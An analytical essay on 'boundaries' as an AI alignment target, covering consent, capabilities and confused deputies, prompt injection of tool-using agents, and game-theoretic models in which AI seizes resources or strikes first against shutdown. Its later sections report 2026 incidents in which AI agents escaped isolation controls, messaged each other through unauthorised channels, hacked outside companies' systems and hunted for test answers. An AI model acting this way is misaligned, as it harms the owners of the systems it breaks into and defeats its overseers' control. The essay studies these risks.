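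The commissioners also didn't think respect for persons was enough. They added *beneficence*, an obligation to secure people's well-being, and justice in deciding who bears the burdens of research. This weakens the Belmont Report as a precedent for an alignment target of respect alone.

### Cases where the body's boundary is in dispute

A commenter on Dalrymple's dialogue asked how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in a person's breath is acceptable. Regulators answer a similar question for food additives. Toxicologists typically look for the largest daily dose that does animals no observable harm, say 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. By convention, they then divide by 100, which allows a factor of ten for people being more sensitive than animals and another ten for some people being more sensitive than others.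 The limit is then 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. A dose below the limit can still be a violation. A man who secretly puts one milligram of the additive in a colleague's coffee has wronged her, though she wouldn't mind the same amount in a biscuit.

The commenter also asked whether euthanasia always violates a boundary. If a person's boundary exists to keep her body alive, as Critch's definition of a living system suggests, then a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection violates it even at her request. If it exists so that she can decide what happens to her, the injection is more like the surgeon's cut. The Netherlands permits euthanasia under certain conditions, but most countries treat it as a crime. An AI system that only respects boundaries can just decline to give the injection, but one that protects them must decide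 whether to stop the doctor.

The commenter also asks when a foetus gets a boundary of its own. Measuring its body does little to answer this, because people on both sides of the argument can agree on where that body ends. They disagree about whether the foetus has a claim against others, and about how such a claim weighs against that of the woman whose body encloses it. Legislators have set limits on abortion at different numbers of weeks, and biology alone isn't enough to decide between them.

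Some people have an undisputed boundary but cannot give or refuse consent. Suppose an AI-run ambulance finds a man on the pavement whose heart has stopped. If it may not touch him without his consent, he will die. Doctors in most countries may treat him because the law presumes that he would agree, which is a guess about what he values, though an easy one.

For people who can't make their own decisions for long periods, such as young children and some patients with dementia, the Belmont Report calls for a third party who understands the person's situation, acts in her interest and can withdraw her from the research. It also calls for researchers to honour her objections, unless the research offers a therapy that she can't get elsewhere. A child who pulls her arm away from the needle can end her part in a study that only collects blood, but not necessarily in a trial of a potentially life-saving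 drug available only in the trial.

### A firm, a family and a state

A firm has no physical boundary like skin. Its staff go home, its files may sit on another company's servers, and a contractor may work beside its employees for years without belonging to it. Documents such as a register entry, contracts and deeds make it a single thing. An AI system could read these documents, so the boundary of a firm may be clearer than that of a mind, but the documents define the firm only because a legal system recognizes them.

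It is also less obvious who can consent for an institution than for a person. A receptionist can let a visitor into the lobby but can't sell the building. The directors can sell the building, but a merger usually needs a vote of the shareholders, and in some places the holders of 51% of the shares can bind the other 49%. A firm can therefore count as having agreed to a merger when the holders of nearly half its shares refused and nobody asked its employees.

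An institution's boundary can conflict with the boundaries of the people inside it. English judges treated marriage as a wife's standing consent to sex, so a husband could not be guilty of raping her, until the House of Lords abandoned that rule in 1991. Before then, an AI system that protected the family as a unit, on the terms the law gave it, would have kept the police out of the house, while a system that protected each person would have called them. In the discussion of the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a commenter expected many such conflicts between levels and doubted that any single rule could settle them.

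Putting the individual first would settle many of these cases, including this one. But it is a moral position that some communities reject, and without exceptions it would forbid taxes and prisons. The exceptions need reasons that the theory of boundaries can't supply.

States often claim that nature drew their borders. In the 1860s the Rio Grande, which separates Mexico from Texas, moved south at El Paso and left several hundred acres of Mexican land on the American side. After about a century of argument, the two governments agreed on a new line in 1963 and put the river in a concrete channel to keep it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that claims about natural frontiers have helped cause some of the worst episodes in history, and even Lord Curzon, a champion of the British Empire, recognised this. If a government's AI system "detected" its true borders, the government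 could make such claims with more authority.

Many people think some boundaries deserve to be overridden. East Germany refused to let most of its citizens leave, and few people today would blame those who tunnelled under the Berlin Wall. Patents are a stranger case, because they don't enclose a space that someone could enter. A patent lets its owner stop other people from making something with their own tools in their own workshops, so enforcing it means intruding on their domains.

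An AI system that followed the law in every such case would sometimes respect boundaries that it shouldn't. But a system that respected only the boundaries it considered just would need its own theory of justice, and people couldn't predict which of their boundaries it would respect. Waiting for a court to cancel a bad patent does much less harm than waiting for the Berlin Wall to come down, which left people without their freedom for 28 years. However, a system that only respected that border would at least have had no duty to help guard it.

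The commenter who asked about toxins thought that relying on law and custom for boundaries such as property and local sovereignty would make AI systems easier to deploy, because developers could build them to fit boundaries the law already protects. Companies will probably take this approach, but they would still have to choose which law applies when, for example, a server in Virginia handles a German customer's request about a patient in India.

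### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

The boundary of a computer program can be exact because people built it. The processor and the operating system give each running program a part of the memory, and a program that tries to read outside its own part gets an error.

Permission to reach other things, such as files, usually takes one of two forms. An *access list* belongs to the file and names the users who may read or change it. When a program asks for the file, the operating system checks whose authority the program is running under. An object capability, the unforgeable reference that Duettmann and Miller favour, belongs to the program that uses the file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two systems behave very differently once programs begin to act on behalf of others, and *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence,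 and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves formally that they are fundamentally different. They can look like the same information stored in different places because, in a grid with users down the side and files along the top, an access list is a column and a user's set of capabilities is a row.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic illustration, a story it describes as nearly true. A company called Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive a report on the work. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system folder, so engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that folder, where Tymshare kept its billing records too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his report. He had no permission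 to write there, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the report overwrote the bills.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for both Tymshare and the customer and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using. Checking for the name of the billing file wouldn't have solved this, because the folder held other sensitive files. Engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The rule for when a program could open a file grew to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors".

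With capabilities, the compiler holds one for its statistics file and receives another from the customer for the report. The customer can't hand over a capability for the billing file because he doesn't have one.

Capabilities also let an owner withdraw consent. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a file for a week. She gives him a capability for a forwarding program, which passes his requests to the file, and she keeps a switch that turns the program off. Once she turns it off, Bob's capability is useless, and so is any copy he has given Ted. A volunteer in a medical study has a similar right to withdraw at any time, though withdrawing can't undo an injection she has already had.

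Engineers can therefore list everything the compiler can reach without a theory of what anyone values. But the list includes only the permissions that somebody granted, which at Tymshare were broader than anyone intended, and the computer enforced them anyway. Engineers also cannot tell from the code who is entitled to grant permission. For example, a laptop may belong to an employer, the account on it to an employee, and the photographs stored there may show the employee's children.

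### When the deputy is a language model

The gap between what an owner permitted and what they wanted is wider for AI agents, because agents read text written by strangers while holding their owner's permissions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data, and suggests developers think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

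*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical failure. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) notes that in such cases the agent is authorized but the use is not intended.

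Some of these failures have an exact remedy. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), someone asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The agent can access the personnel database but the person can't, so the agent should act with that person's permissions instead of its own.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives AI agents capabilities tied to the purpose of a task. It proves that this stops an agent from sending data to unapproved outside destinations, widening its own permissions, or using permissions that the user has withdrawn. It also proves that such remedies have a limit, because a capability monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders.

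Suppose an agent with permission to post updates on a company's public web page follows a hidden instruction to include next month's prices. The page is an approved destination, so the agent stays within its permissions. To catch the leak, a person or program has to read the update and judge whether the company would want to publish the prices.

### Who has a boundary that others must respect

The customer who overwrote the billing file wronged Tymshare, not the compiler he tricked into doing it. A program can have an exact boundary without having *standing*, which here means being someone whose consent others need. In the dialogue, Dalrymple agreed that he mainly has in mind the boundaries of humans, "to some degree" those of plants and animals, and perhaps those of nations and institutions.

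That degree matters for a system that protects boundaries. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. If killing a chicken counted for a thousandth as much as killing a person, farming would be as bad as 80 million murders a year, compared with under half a million actual murders. A system that tried to minimise the weighted total of killings would act against farms long before it acted against murderers. Some people would welcome this and others would find it monstrous. The theory of boundaries can't settle the disagreement, because a chicken's skin separates inside from outside about as well as a person's does. Bacteria have membranes too, and a course of antibiotics destroys huge numbers of them.

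One way to choose is to give standing only to conscious beings, but that requires answering one of the hardest questions in science instead of taking a measurement. The same commenter on the *compilation* asked whether an animal's consciousness is located only in its brain, in its whole body or beyond its body, and then asked the same about AI systems.

Critch's examples of boundaries include separated social groups, and two friends who work closely together arguably form a unit with an inside and an outside. But 20 people can form more than a million different groups, and no system could ask every group for consent. The simplest answer is to protect a group only as far as its members want, though a sect that forbids its members to leave would reject this.

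The Foresight Institute expects AI systems to take part in voluntary cooperation as players in their own right. If they have standing, they are hard to count, because an operator can run a million copies of a model today and ten tomorrow. But people could wrong AI systems on the same scale if the systems have no standing and some turn out to have interests of their own. Human law offers little help because nothing it has dealt with before could copy itself.

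Dalrymple's main plan is for people to identify which things in the AI's model of the world have boundaries, perhaps as a separate layer of interpretation. He has also considered building the concept of a boundary into how the system models everything, so that it is more likely to include beings that matter morally. If people write the labels, others can inspect and object to them, but whoever writes them decides who has standing.

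### How much of the value problem comes back

Choosing which boundaries count means choosing what matters, so supporters of this approach still face the question of whose values to use. Measurement can't determine how much smoke is too much, when the police may enter a family's home, or whether a chicken's boundaries count.

But the remaining choice requires much less than a full account of human values, mainly because an AI system can ask for consent. Suppose a system could change Ruth's life in 1,000 ways. To respect her boundaries, it needs to know only which changes require her permission. It can then ask her, so nobody has to write down her values or predict which changes she would like. The surgeon similarly doesn't need a theory of why his patient wants to live.

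Societies have also already made many of the remaining judgements. Lawyers have defined trespass, assault and fraud in great detail, while no comparable code exists for a good life. Countries whose laws differ on euthanasia all forbid poisoning a city.

Mistakes about exactly where a line falls often do limited damage too. If regulators had set the limit in the additive example ten times too high, a 70-kilogram person could take 350 milligrams a day, which is still a tenth of the dose that did animals no harm, scaled to body weight. The commenter who raised the hard cases guessed that boundaries that emerge without appeal to preferences might be enough to preserve life. That seems plausible for poison and violence, but not for air, water or land, which need their own rules.

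Asking for consent does much less to avoid the need to specify values when the person can't answer. Somebody has to judge what is good for an infant, a patient in a coma or people not yet born, and the answer depends on the judge's own values. Consent also helps less when an AI system is persuasive enough to shape the answer it gets, because somebody must then define valid consent more precisely than the Belmont commissioners could.

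How much of the problem comes back also depends on whether the system respects boundaries or protects them. A system that only respects boundaries can ask or stay away when it is unsure, but the builders of a system that protects them need an answer to nearly every disputed case before they switch it on.

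## Whether AI systems without human values would respect boundaries

Even if engineers could specify every boundary exactly, an AI system would still need some reason not to cross them. A neighbour might leave your bicycle alone because you have a camera and she will want to borrow your ladder next month, or because she doesn't take other people's things. The camera and the ladder are *incentives*, which work as long as she would lose more than she gained by taking the bicycle. Her habit is a *disposition*, which still works when you are away and the camera is broken. An AI system that didn't share human values might have either. The Foresight Institute relies mainly on incentives, while developers who train models to stay within their instructions are trying to produce a disposition.

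### Why crossing might not pay

One incentive is comparative advantage, which the Foresight Institute also counts on. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 worth of legal work, so she hires an accountant who takes an hour and charges $300. Salib and Goldstein think a superhuman AI might hire people for the same reason. They imagine one that only wants to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but it would rather spend its computing power on primes, so it gives people something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for doing the maintenance.

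An AI system can copy itself, so it doesn't run out of hours as Alice does. Salib and Goldstein expect it to run out of chips or electricity instead. An AI that is short of chips has a reason to employ people, because people don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI that is short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

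Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Alice will never pay Betty more than $500, because that is what doing the return herself would cost her. If she learned to do it in three minutes, she would pay at most $50. That limit would return to $500 only if her legal work became worth $10,000 an hour. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade with people generally becomes more valuable as AI systems become more capable. That holds only if the systems get better at their most valuable work faster than they get better at the jobs they would give to people.

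Repeated dealing is another incentive to respect boundaries. A merchant who cheats a customer loses that customer's future business, and perhaps the business of everyone who hears about it. But the threat of losing business matters only to a merchant who needs customers. McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, asks how much AI systems would worry about people refusing to hire them. He notes that people today sometimes fear rejection by the Amish or by cats, but rarely by foragers, and he expects AI systems that become general-purpose agents to stop relying on human employers. Trade in natural resources doesn't provide a lasting incentive either, because a town can sell its copper mine only once.

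Finally, other agents might punish whoever crosses a boundary. The Foresight Institute quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thinks a great many AI systems stopping the occasional bad actor is far more likely than one system becoming a billion times more powerful than everything else. But punishment depends on the other agents noticing the crossing and caring about it. AI systems would care if one of them robbed another, because they could be next, but they may not care if it robbed only people.

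### When taking is cheaper than trading

All three incentives raise the cost of taking something without permission. Suppose a warehouse is worth £100,000 to an AI system, and its owner is willing to sell it for £60,000. The system will buy the warehouse if seizing it would cost more than £60,000, and otherwise seize it. The table gives the costs in three situations, in thousands of pounds.

| | AI about as strong as people | Much stronger, but still trades with people | Much stronger, and no longer needs people |
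|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of seizing the warehouse | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected penalty (chance of punishment × 200) | 50% × 200 = 100 | 10% × 200 = 20 | 10% × 200 = 20 |
| Future trade lost | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Total cost of taking | 230 | 75 | 25 |
| Price if it buys | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| What the AI does | Buys | Buys | Takes |

The systems in the first and last columns have the same goals. The one in the last column behaves differently because it has become stronger and no longer needs people, which is why the Foresight Institute relies so heavily on secure computers and widely spread power.

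In the middle column, the system buys the warehouse because £60,000 is less than £75,000. But if the owner grew up in the building and won't sell at any price, the system takes it, because taking it costs £75,000 and gains £100,000. Incentives strong enough to make an AI system pay are therefore not always strong enough to make it accept a refusal, which respecting a boundary requires. As a result, they give people the least protection for things they would never sell, even though protection matters most there.

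### Legal rights as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein want to use the law to ensure that AI systems gain more by trading than by taking. At present an AI system is its developer's property. If it has goals of its own, the developer has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it, because the company loses any computing power the system spends on those goals. The courts and the police would back the developer. A capable system that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and an AI, with an invented score for each outcome.

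| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of 0 if it does. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by keeping the peace. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't change this, because the AI already expects people to destroy it if they can. Giving it a right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, because it knows people would gain by withdrawing that right later. The two sides also couldn't rely on a court to enforce a peace treaty, because there might be no court left after a successful attack.

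One proposed solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A court can't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, but it can enforce a swap of computing time for a vaccine. In the proposal's model, each exchange earns both sides 3 points and leaves them able to trade again. After 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking. Fines and damages also begin to deter an AI once it owns property it could lose.

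They would deny AI systems other rights, including the rights to copy themselves, improve themselves and keep their workings private. Their reason for denying privacy is that wars often start because each side misjudges the other's strength, so people need to be able to look inside the AI. The theory of boundaries doesn't supply this reason.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases each side had something the other wanted, and neither could easily have done without the other or destroyed it.

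The model also depends on the players being patient. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that if the players cared less about later exchanges than earlier ones, cooperation would generally still win, but only after more exchanges. This holds only if the discount is small. If an AI values each exchange 0.1% less than the one before, all its future exchanges together are worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, so they can never add up to 5,000. Trade wins only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange, or about 20% a year with one exchange a day. The discount includes any chance that the arrangement will end, for example because a new government repeals it or the developer finds a way to replace the system. Developers now replace their best models within months, so an AI that expected the same treatment would have little reason to wait. More frequent trade would help by spreading the risk over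 many more exchanges.

Even with enough patience, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Suppose long-run trade is worth 6,000 points to each side. An AI that thinks people will keep the peace with probability *p* expects 6,000*p* from trading and 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) from attacking. It trades only if *p* is above 50%, or above about 17% if trade is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

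An AI could also keep the peace without respecting human boundaries. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so any deal that gives both more than 40% is better for both. Now suppose the AI has a 90% chance of winning. It expects 72% from fighting and humans expect 8%, so a peaceful deal could leave humans with as little as 8%. They would avoid a war but hand over most of what they had because the AI was stronger, as in Critch's problem of the threatened barn.

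Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this restrains a system strong enough to defeat humanity at little cost. For such a system, they write, "We are dead either way." They claim that rights make a difference mainly for systems about as capable as people, and are more likely to help than harm when they do. They also discuss how rights could backfire if a system used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer needed to cooperate. Passing the law would also be hard, because AI companies would lose a large share of what their systems produce.

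Some researchers have looked for deals that don't need new laws. In 2025 Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggested paying AI systems to reveal that they secretly have other goals and to help with safety work, while the systems are still too weak to take over. The same year Cleo Nardo proposed that people make their promises to AI systems credible by signing enforceable contracts with one another to keep those promises. Like Salib and Goldstein's contracts, these deals can give an AI system only things that somebody is willing to sell.

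### What developers tell their models

Developers try to train the disposition to respect boundaries directly into their models, rather than offering the models payment for it. The largest developers publish documents describing the behaviour they want.

The autumn 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is close to Critch's idea of a scoped agent. OpenAI tells its models to work within a scope agreed with the user and to ask before going beyond it. The scope can cover which sub-goals the models may pursue and which side effects they may cause. OpenAI also tells them not to adopt their own goals. This approach relies mostly on limits and instructions.

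Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on both limits and values. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it asks Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of whoever it works for. It adds a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. These prohibitions are side constraints in Nozick's sense, so Claude can always comply with them all by refusing to act.

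Anthropic also explains why it doesn't rely on rules alone. It considered training a model to have no values of its own and care only about following directions from an outside source. It worries that if such a model ever rejected the directions, it would have no other reason to behave decently. It also worries about a model that acts only on its own judgement of what is right, since that judgement may be wrong. It therefore hopes that limits and values will each protect people if the other fails.

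The worry about rules directly challenges the idea of a boundary-respecting AI with no interest in people, though Anthropic doesn't present it that way. It is an argument rather than an experimental result, and one weakness is that if a model can come to reject its rules, it might also come to reject its values, perhaps at the same time.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The best-known test of these dispositions happened by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A powerful model that OpenAI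 used only for internal research was mainly responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The models crossed two owners' boundaries, OpenAI's and Hugging Face's. They didn't need a written rule to learn that they were confined, since they had to defeat the controls that confined them. Nothing suggests that they wanted to do harm. OpenAI said they were only trying to solve the evaluation, Fortune (2026) reports. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told the magazine that the agent was exploring what it could do and behaving fairly cautiously. Fortune says the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, while METR thought they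 mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored. On either account, they crossed the boundaries to get something they could use for the test.

Contract rights wouldn't have prevented this. The agents wanted information that would help them pass a test, and testers have good reason not to sell it, since that would make the test worthless. So the agents were like the AI that wants a warehouse whose owner refuses to sell. The incident is also discouraging for those who hope AI systems will police each other, because hundreds of agents joined in. But Altman was thinking of many different systems, and these agents were mostly closely related systems that OpenAI had given similar tasks.

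How much the incident reveals about training is less clear, because the models were under reduced safeguards and OpenAI was testing their ability to find ways into computers. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be so, but external guardrails don't change what the model is inclined to do. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

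The behaviour had also emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that its agents reached other outside companies' systems too. The independent analysis covers only one week of this months-long pattern, because OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out.

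Other cases arose from more ordinary work. In September the New York Times reported at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites. In the May case, the agent had been given only simple data retrieval tasks, according to Slashdot's summary of the report, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026). Nobody had told these agents to break in. Perhaps nobody had told them not to either, but an employee sent to look up some figures wouldn't need to be told not to commit burglary. The same month it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. The agent broke through the government's boundary, but patients also have an interest in who can enter such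 a database, and nobody could have asked them all.

On 15 October India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, announced that AI agents had exceeded the authorisation of their tasks and read the business records of Indian organisations, including personal data. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes two of the cases. In one, agents working with information from an American company went beyond the restrictions on their task and entered the systems of a firm near Delhi that did work for that company. The American company had agreed to the research, but that didn't give the agents the Indian firm's consent. The other case resembles the earlier example of the lock and the stolen code, except that the agents used passwords a business had left exposed in plain text.

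A senior official told the newspaper that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company responded to the newspaper's questions, and CERT-In named no developers. If the official is right, the problem isn't limited to how one developer writes rules.

None of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions. The developers found them in internal reviews and reported them. A victim can't penalise an intruder it never detects. In the warehouse example, cutting the chance of punishment from 10% to zero lowers the cost of taking from £75,000 to £55,000, and the much stronger AI that still trades with people takes the warehouse instead of buying it. For now, victims depend on developers to monitor their own agents and report intrusions.

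Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* warns against confusing these cases with deliberate crime. In September the security firm GreyNoise described a campaign in which human attackers deliberately used AI as a tool to break into at least 395 organisations in 48 countries.

Controlled tests are a better guide to how common such cases are than newspaper reports, which show only how bad they can be. In a UK AI Security Institute test with safeguards switched off, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% of runs. The rate may be lower in ordinary use, where products have safeguards and the work may offer less temptation. But OpenAI found the problem serious enough to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September Reuters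 report citing the Wall Street Journal.

Current training therefore doesn't reliably make AI agents respect other people's boundaries, even when they run into a barrier or their task is restricted. There are at least two possible reasons. An agent may not recognise a boundary, as might happen when it finds a password in a public file. Paul Cragg, of the security firm NormCyber, told ITPro that agents don't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. Or an agent may recognise the boundary and cross it because that helps with the task, which seems to better explain the Hugging Face attack. Clearer permissions would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

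The incidents can't show whether training on values would have worked better, because the developers had trained these models on a mixture of instructions, prohibitions and human judgements of good behaviour. Critics of boundaries and critics of value alignment can therefore both cite the failures as evidence. A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model. Researchers would train one to stay within its scope without any appeal to human welfare, and the other to care about the people its actions affect without any rule about scope. They would then give both the same tasks, with a shortcut available outside the assigned scope. If one copy took the shortcut in 8% of runs and the other in 4%, the researchers would need about 550 runs of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
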